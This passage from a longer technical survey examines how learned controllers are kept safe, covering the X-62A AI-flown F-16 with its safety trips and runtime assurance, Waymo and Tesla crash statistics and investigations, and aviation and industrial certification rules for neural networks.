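The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, AI agents from four organisations flew the jet against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The agency's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

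The agents learned by flying billions of simulated engagements. Early versions beat human pilots in simulation but had not yet learned the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the developers added those rules before the live flights.

The aircraft did not depend on the agents to obey them. Since the late 1990s it has had a system of *safety trips*, which monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they’re going bad initially" before they slowly improve. This fits the condition for a sound switch, because the monitor has to leave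 room for the recovery. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler gives no figure for automatic disengagements. Officials declined to say how often the AI won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

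The flights prove little statistically. Even if no pilot had needed to take over on any of the programme's 21 test flights, the true takeover rate could still be about one flight in seven, by the same calculation as for the insulin trials. The teams also made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way, so the flights were not repeated trials of one controller. This shows the main practical benefit of fixed limits, which is that the developers could replace an agent between flights, and sometimes during one, without starting the safety argument again.

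### A gentler way to take over

An abrupt trip ends the test and is unpleasant for the crew. Singletary and colleagues tried a smoother method on the X-62A in September 2024. Many times a second, their program, Guardrails, predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began now. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The program calculates a margin h, which is positive if the whole turn would stay within the limits and end in a state that the backup can maintain. It then mixes the two commands:

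command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup's command), with λ = e^(−β·h)

where β is a positive constant that sets how early the backup begins to interfere. Far from any limit, h is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot flies normally. As h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a boundary at 40 degrees per second and the backup wants to roll away at 20. With λ = 0.2 the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 28, and with λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 14.

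Singletary and colleagues prove that this mixture keeps the modeled aircraft within the set of states from which the backup can recover. The proof holds for any pilot, human or artificial, as long as the commands are not too erratic for the proof to apply. The model treats the aircraft as a point with eight state variables, leaves out wind and assumes that the jet follows commands with a simple lag.

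In the tests, a human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and its airspace boundary, and the team counts all 14 test points as successes. But the acceleration on the crew exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real jet responds to commands in a more complicated way than the model does. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed between the pilot and the backup. A more forceful backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

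The overshoots resemble the problem with InnoCube's wheels on a smaller scale, and an extra margin wide enough to cover the model's error would prevent them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Flights since the dogfights

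In a later X-62A project, student test pilots loaded agents onto a tablet, connected it to the jet and let the agents dodge simulated missiles. The crew took over once an agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded its safety parameters, according to Aerospace America. The project also tested monitors that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Such a monitor could warn of a simulation-to-reality gap before the aircraft nears any limit, although a difference in behaviour is not always dangerous.

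In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, but not the number of attempts. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, at the same time, the school tested stricter rules to keep agents within limits that the operator sets.

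By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a modified standard F-16 in Florida. DARPA (2026) says the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged and the pilot can move between human and AI control with one switch.

These aircraft all carry a person who can take over. The Air Force wants to use what it learns from them for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, where the automatic backup has to finish the recovery without a pilot in the cockpit. Learned agents flew one such drone, the XQ-58A, in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a hazard analysis done before that flight, which looked for unsafe interactions across the whole system, including its operators.

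## Self-driving cars: evidence from miles driven instead of proof

The X-62A's learned pilots flew with a trained human who could take over. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no one in the driver's seat. Nobody has proved that its cars avoid collisions, even in the limited sense in which Teuber and colleagues proved it for a cruise controller. Waymo's cars are therefore the main counterexample to the view that engineers must show a neural controller correct in its control loop before anyone uses it. The case for their safety rests largely on crash records.

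### From camera images to steering

A colour camera image of 1,280 by 960 pixels reaches the computer as a grid of about 3.7 million numbers, while each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input. The early layers of a typical vision network combine neighbouring pixels into simple features such as edges, and later layers combine those into larger patterns.

*Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to turn camera images into driving commands. In *mediated perception*, several components identify lanes, signs, vehicles and pedestrians, and another program uses the results to choose speed and direction. In a *behaviour reflex* design, one network maps images directly to commands. Engineers train this network on recordings of a human driver's steering and the matching camera images. A good driver's recordings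 contain few images of a car that is already leaving its lane, so the network has few examples of how to recover, a weakness it shares with all controllers trained by copying.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is close to the single-network design. According to Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12, one end-to-end network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Newsday reports that the software relies on cameras alone, while other developers add radar or lidar. A human driver must watch the road and is responsible for intervening.

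Waymo also uses large learned models, but according to its published descriptions, its system also produces explicit intermediate information about objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. The cars can also send a request for help to a remote worker in unusual situations. This gives the system more chances to catch a mistake by one network, although outsiders can't measure how many mistakes these checks catch.

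### No formula for a pedestrian

The loop of a camera-driven car has the form

x' = f(x, u, w), with u = N(c(x, e))

where x is the state of the car and its surroundings, u the command, and w whatever other road users do. N is the network. The function c stands for the camera, which turns the state and everything that affects appearance, e, into an image. Engineers know N exactly and have good models of how a car moves. But nobody has a complete c, because it would have to cover every combination of light, weather, clothing and street furniture, and nobody has a full model of w.

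Without c, engineers cannot write the specification. To check the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead", a verifier needs the set of all images in which a pedestrian is ahead, including a pedestrian in a raincoat at night and one half hidden by a van, and no formula describes that set. Engineers can prove that the network's output for a single photograph stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. This network-level property does not cover a different pedestrian in the same place, because that changes the pixels far more.

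If w could take any value, a car would have to drive too slowly to be of much use before anyone could prove it safe. Suppose a pedestrian may step out two metres ahead of the car at any moment, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Even with no reaction time, it can stop within two metres only if it is travelling at about 4.5 metres per second (16 kilometres per hour) or less, so it would have to pass every pavement that slowly. A proof for ordinary driving therefore has to assume that people usually behave reasonably, which someone must then justify with data.

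Xiang and colleagues describe Sim-ATAV, a program that tests a self-driving car's whole control loop in a simulator with generated camera images. It picks its first tests with a *covering array*, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of settings. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 tests can cover every pair of values. The program then searches for variations that make the car misbehave, but it cannot show that no failures remain.

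Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) went further in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysing a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway from camera images. They trained a second network to generate the image the camera would produce, given the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra numbers for variations in appearance. Joining the two networks gives one network with only a few inputs, which a verifier can analyse together with the aircraft's motion. The result holds only for images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these cover what the real camera would see. That would be harder for a street, which is a much more complex scene than a runway.

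Xiang and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify all parts of such a system, and put more hope in runtime monitors. But a car's monitor usually has to locate pedestrians, so it has the same perception problem.

### How many miles are enough

The alternative is to treat the car as a black box and count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research institute RAND, started from the human record. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and the 32,719 deaths in 2013 come to 1.09 per 100 million miles. As with the insulin trials, a record without any events rules out rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, where n is now the number of miles. To rule out a rate above the human one, the cars must therefore drive

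n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes the report's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

This shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Showing that they are better takes more miles, because the difference between the two rates is smaller than the rates themselves. If the cars' true rate is 20 per cent lower, over 5 billion miles people would cause about 54.5 deaths and the cars 43.6. A count of 43.6 typically varies by its square root, 6.6. The gap of 10.9 is about 1.65 times that, just enough for 95 per cent confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites the 5 billion miles from RAND, along with a Volvo estimate of the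 same distance for a 50 per cent improvement. It objects that all these models use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

Estimating the rate of more frequent events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that a driverless car matches that rate. This is why the best evidence about driverless cars concerns injuries rather than deaths.

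### When the software changes

All these figures assume a single fixed rate, but an update replaces the controller and can change that rate. In the single-state loop, a plant with a = 1.45 is stable with the command −0.5x, because each step multiplies the state by 0.95. Changing the network to −0.4x raises the factor to 1.05 and makes the loop unstable, which no number of good runs with the old weight would have revealed.

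A fleet that drove 3 million miles a week and got new software every eight weeks would cover 24 million miles with each version, which is plenty for comparing minor injuries. It would need about 92 weeks to drive 275 million miles with one version.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, and says that dividing them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. Pooling is normal in research on car safety, and most of Waymo's miles are recent. But the pooled record is evidence about a series of controllers and the company's process for releasing them. It is evidence that the newest version is safe only if that process reliably catches updates that make the cars less safe. The same caution applies when the cars start driving in a new city, on motorways or in snow.

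### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on the same kinds of surface streets in five areas. Its crash counts come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figures come from police reports and are weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
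|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. A few may be missing, because Waymo leaves a case out of this category when it cannot obtain the police report in time, but ten more would still leave a reduction of about 78 per cent. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with a predicted 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with a predicted 169.

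Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. Its distance is just short of RAND's 275 million miles, so it would not be quite enough even if there had been no deaths. Human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 rate.

The human benchmark requires several judgements. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would therefore make the fleet look twice as bad.

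In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo drove in a different mix of cities from the human drivers, but its rate is still 67 per cent lower when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city.

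The city figures vary more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a rate 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. The San Francisco result also depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo uses 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 for a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only 48 per cent below theirs. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable because crowded city streets have more crashes, but the size of the benefit in San Francisco is uncertain.

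In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) avoids the mileage problem by examining the proportions of different crash types, and so can include every US operator. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40 per cent less often than human drivers, which counts against the explanation that driverless cars produce this ratio by braking abruptly and causing others to hit them.

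Jang also found two sources of bias. About half of the driverless cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the gap in the share of crashes with injuries. The operators also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model identified it as the striking car from the descriptions in only 7. Empty cars are unlikely to explain Waymo's whole advantage, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deployed them also fell by 82 per cent.

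### Investigations into Tesla

The evidence on Tesla is much harder to interpret. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. FSD includes a runtime monitor that should detect when the cameras can no longer work properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. In further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

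This inquiry was one of several. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

| Opened | Subject | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Late crash reports | – |
| October 2025 | Traffic violations with FSD engaged | 2.9 million |
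| March 2026, upgraded from October 2024 | Poor visibility | 3.2 million |
| September 2026 | How Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals | About 1,000 |
| October 2026 | Petition about robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 |

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) includes cases of cars driving through red lights. Electrek reported 58 incidents in that inquiry by March 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition involving four reported incidents and no crashes. NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition.

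In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records. Software that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it. In one fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

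Nine crashes among millions of cars do not establish a high crash rate, and the inquiry's documents don't give the mileage needed to calculate the rate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. It also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", a word that software engineers normally use for something that worked before an update and fails after it. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes, and Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that a car cannot send Tesla data if the crash destroys its communication system.

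### Enough, or too late

Supporters of measured safety argue that the public should judge these cars by their driving record. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that the right test is "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not a single viral video. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and if a technology prevents most serious crashes, using it before anyone can prove a theorem about it would save lives. The driving record also covers things that every proof in the earlier sections leaves out, such as dirty sensors, odd behaviour by other drivers and errors in the model of the plant.

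But the measurements are available only after people have taken the risk. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would on average be involved in three deaths over 275 million miles. The first cars on the road have no such record. For even rarer failures, no realistic amount of driving provides enough evidence. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, wrote in December 2025 in the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that researchers have since found many limits to using RAND's calculation as evidence of acceptable safety.

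Systematic faults are a more serious difficulty, because every car in a fleet can run the same weights. A thousand human drivers make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of a network may all miss the same kind of obstacle in the same light. Suppose a system has half the human crash rate in normal conditions and 20 times the human rate in strong glare, which makes up 1 per cent of its miles. Its average is

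0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.695

so it appears 30 per cent safer than people while being extremely dangerous in glare. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

The Waymo figures are strong enough to show that evidence other than a proof can support the use of a learned controller. But they are specific to Waymo's cars, streets and release process, so they do not help a company about to put its first driverless car on the road.

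### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim might be that a car poses no unreasonable risk in a particular city. Engineers divide this into claims about individual hazards, such as "the car detects that its cameras are blinded early enough to stop", and support each with evidence. The evidence can be a proof about the braking controller, simulations of rare events, track tests or miles driven on the road. An assessor then looks for missing hazards and weak steps in the argument.

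Waymo says it decides whether each new software version is ready by testing it against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation, and that its safety case includes independent analysis of this process. Crash statistics serve as a check afterwards, and Waymo does not argue that they are enough on their own. One of its tests compares the car with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the danger. In another, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

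A good safety case could have exposed the weakness that NHTSA is now investigating in FSD. In its July request, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes before it warns the driver. The developer would have needed those numbers before release to support a claim about blinded cameras. Safety cases also have weaknesses. The developer usually writes the argument, nobody has a formula for how much evidence is enough, and the argument doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought of.

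The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, follow this approach. The manufacturer must document the hazards, its safety concept and the evidence that no unreasonable risk remains, and the approval authority examines the documents and runs its own tests. The regulation's suggested target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour, so manufacturers have to rely mainly on other evidence before approval. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than the average driver used in most crash comparisons.

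American federal law requires no such approval. Manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened its audit on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin.

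## What aviation and industrial rules ask of a learned controller

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but an aircraft maker must convince an aviation authority that a new design is safe before it carries passengers. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) quote a typical requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. By the calculation used for the insulin trials, demonstrating that rate in flight would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Aviation authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked each part.

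### From a requirement to a line of code

Engineers begin with what the aircraft must do, then derive what each system must do, and then what each *item*, a single piece of software or hardware, must do. The standard ARP4754A covers this breakdown, and DO-178C covers the development of the software items. A safety assessment gives each item a *development assurance level*, which sets how rigorously it must be developed. The Air Current explains that the levels run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for items with no effect on safety.

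Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when a possible collision is less than 30 seconds away. The warning system must then estimate the time remaining, so its software must divide the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed and raise an alert when the result falls below 30 seconds. If the other aircraft is 12,000 feet away and closing at 500 feet per second, the result is 24 seconds and the alert sounds. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the line of code that does the division and to the test that checks it. The reviewer can also trace code back to requirements, because code with no requirement behind it may do something nobody asked for.

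### Why weights do not trace to requirements

In the two-neuron controller from the first section, the first neuron contributes −0.5·max(0, x) to the command. An engineer could double its input weight and halve its output weight:

−0.25·max(0, 2x) = −0.5·max(0, x)

Two weights can change while the controller behaves exactly as before, so no requirement could specify either weight on its own. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and the 45 networks together have nearly 600,000.

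The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) describes the same break, in which a designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe a learned network and so cannot check them against the requirements at the level above.

Clavière and colleagues give two reasons why the conventional route fails. First, engineers usually cannot write a complete specification for the network. They have a set of examples, which gives the right output at some points but not between them. Second, even with a complete specification, training does not guarantee that the network meets it exactly, so proving that it does may be impossible.

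Collision avoidance is a partial exception to the first reason, because the original table gives an advisory at every grid point. It is a good example of the second reason, because the networks that Christensen and colleagues trained disagreed with their tables at up to 3 per cent of the entries and would have failed a check for exact agreement.

The first reason is also not absolute. The controller envelopes that Teuber and colleagues used are complete safety requirements, and a proof links each one to the requirement that the aircraft or car must not crash. The network as a whole can comply with these envelopes, although its individual weights remain untraceable. But somebody must first prove an envelope for the plant.

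Clavière and colleagues propose skipping the item level and computing the reachable set of the whole loop. They apply this to ACAS Xu with both aircraft at the same altitude, the ownship flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The ownship first detects the intruder from 8,000 feet away. The networks run once a second, and each command takes effect one second after the reading it is based on, to allow for computing time. The reachable sets cover every moment between commands.

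On these figures, two aircraft in an exact head-on encounter are 6,700 feet apart when the first command takes effect. Even if that command is a strong turn and the ownship keeps turning, they pass about 485 feet apart, which counts as a collision because it is less than 500 feet. No network could meet the specification from that starting state. The fault is in the assumed sensor range, so a check of the network alone would miss it. Only an analysis that includes the aircraft's motion can find it.

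### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in working out a replacement for tracing, an approach it calls *learning assurance*. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, explains that the focus of the evidence moves from the code to the data. The developer has to show that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the network performs well in situations that were not in the training data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and the learning, which makes a W.

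The developer must also declare the system's operating range, which EASA calls the *operational domain*, and a more detailed range for the learned part. EASA treats this declaration as a "proxy" for tracing. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least say that it occurred under conditions the developer had examined. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty.

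This substitute is sensible for some purposes but weaker than what it replaces. A declared range shows an assessor where the evidence applies, but not whether the commands inside that range are right. The ACAS Xu prototype caused near collisions well inside its declared range. Evidence about the data also can't establish how the network will behave in a closed loop with the plant. The network u = −0.5x could match its training data perfectly, and its closed loop with the plant a = 1.6 would still be unstable.

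Declaring the range is hard for any system that uses camera images. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that these declared domains are central to learning assurance, but EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define them.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks not only for good data but also for requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will notice if performance gets worse in service.

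### Four levels of authority

How much EASA expects also depends on how much authority the system has.

| Level | What the system does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | It has no link to any decision |
| 1 | Assists a person with information or suggestions | The person |
| 2 | Selects and carries out some actions | The system, while a person oversees it and can override it |
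| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | The system |

A collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot is at Level 1. If the aircraft follows that advice automatically, the same networks, with unchanged weights, are at Level 2 or 3. Most of the controllers in the earlier sections send their commands straight to the plant, so they would be at Level 2 or higher.

Level 3 has two forms. In one, a person watches from a distance and steps in when the system raises an alert. In the other, no person takes part. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes an independent "operational oversight system" for this second form, which is a runtime monitor like the one in InnoCube's Safety Cage.

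The concept paper also allows evidence from service. A developer could run a system in "shadow operations", where it receives real data but does not control anything. This is a safe way to find unexpected inputs. But it leaves a controller's loop open, because the network's commands don't affect its next inputs. Shadow operations therefore cannot reveal an oscillation like the ones on the F-15, or the gradual drift that can follow when a copy takes over from the original.

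The paper also proposes that if a learned system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level it requires of that system by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Conventional certification considers only what happens when a system fails. Like the argument for judging robotaxis by their overall record, the proposal could let a good average hide dangerous exceptions.

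### What Europe has proposed so far

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the European Union's AI Act with what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. In *supervised* learning, every training example comes with the right answer, as when a network learns to copy a table or a model predictive controller. In *unsupervised* learning, the program looks for patterns in data without such answers. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning later.

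Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework deliberately limits how critical a system may be at first, and rules out adaptive or continuous learning. These exclusions matter more for controllers than for most other uses of AI. The ban on learning excludes controllers like the one on the F-15, whose weights changed in flight.

Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

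The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released on 3 June and opened to comments until 12 August, goes beyond the proposal by adding reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3. Learning assurance is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because there is no set of correct answers to inspect, so an assessor has to examine the simulator and the reward instead. On InnoCube, an assessor would have needed to notice that the simulated wheels always started on time.

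The concept papers are not law. EASA states in the previous issue, from March 2024, that the document "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can make a concept paper binding for a single project through a *special condition*, a requirement it adds when the existing rules do not cover a new feature. One such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), followed proposals to put a trained neural network into aircraft systems. It requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper. That paper dealt only with Level 1, so the condition suits a system that advises, not a controller that acts by itself.

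### A draft standard with narrow limits

Regulators usually leave technical detail to industry standards. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, has been working on a machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its first formal ballot, in spring 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard is still a draft, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026.

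The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn by supervised training before use and stay fixed afterwards. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, which is for failures that aviation rules class as major. A developer therefore may not use it if the safety assessment demands level B, for hazardous failures, or level A, for catastrophic ones such as an airliner crash.

For a small drone, the FAA suggests that level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. The draft could then cover a neural flight controller for such a drone if engineers trained it to copy an existing controller, but it would not cover one trained by reinforcement learning, like the one in *RAPTOR*. EUROCAE expects to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would need.

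The committee wraps the network and its data processing into one unit, the *machine learning constituent*. The new standard applies inside this unit, and the existing system standards continue to apply outside it. The industry therefore does not have to rewrite its existing standards, and questions about the loop are left to the conventional safety assessment. The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is too narrow for a controller because the error that a loop can tolerate depends on the plant, as it did for the copying error of 0.1 in the single-state example. Engineers therefore have to analyse the loop before they can set a sensible threshold.

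### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA does not expect to need new regulations for neural networks whose weights are fixed. Its existing rules for aircraft equipment require that a system perform its intended function and that its failures not create an unacceptable hazard, but they do not prescribe how to show this. The FAA accepts that its current software guidance is inadequate for neural networks. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA page on machine learning, says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

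Until better guidance exists, the FAA and each applicant agree on the evidence for each project in an *issue paper*. The FAA wants companies to begin with less critical systems, and plans to base general policy on that experience. According to the roadmap, one type of evidence is unlikely to suit every application. Deciding case by case is flexible, but a company cannot know in advance what the FAA will accept, and the roadmap describes this uncertainty as a barrier.

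The roadmap separates *learned* AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from *learning* AI, whose weights change. Every new version of a learned network has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often a developer can update it. For learning AI, the evidence must cover the learning process itself, as with the update laws in the first section. The FAA gave learning AI a lower priority and expected it to remain a research topic for more than three years. It thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

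The roadmap includes formal methods and runtime monitoring as research subjects. One of its questions about monitored systems is why the backup isn't the main controller, if engineers can guarantee that the backup is safe. The earlier cases suggest that such backups are safe because they do very little, and so they cannot carry out the mission. InnoCube's backup leaves the satellite tumbling, and the X-62A's backup in the Guardrails tests only turns the jet around.

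*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also covers runtime monitoring. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and concludes that safety assurance needs significant advances before critical aircraft systems can use AI.

### Industrial plants

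Chemical works, refineries and similar plants often use one system to keep the process at its operating point and a separate one, the *safety instrumented system*, to shut the process down or open a relief valve when a measurement crosses a limit. The main standard for safety instrumented systems is IEC 61511. Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from the European particle physics laboratory, that the standard does not address neural networks in that role.

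The standard therefore gives engineers no method for showing that a network is safe enough to perform the shutdown function. If the network is instead used in the ordinary control loop, the conventional protection system can back it up, much as the safety trips back up the learned pilots of the X-62A, and the safety evidence for the protection system does not depend on the network.

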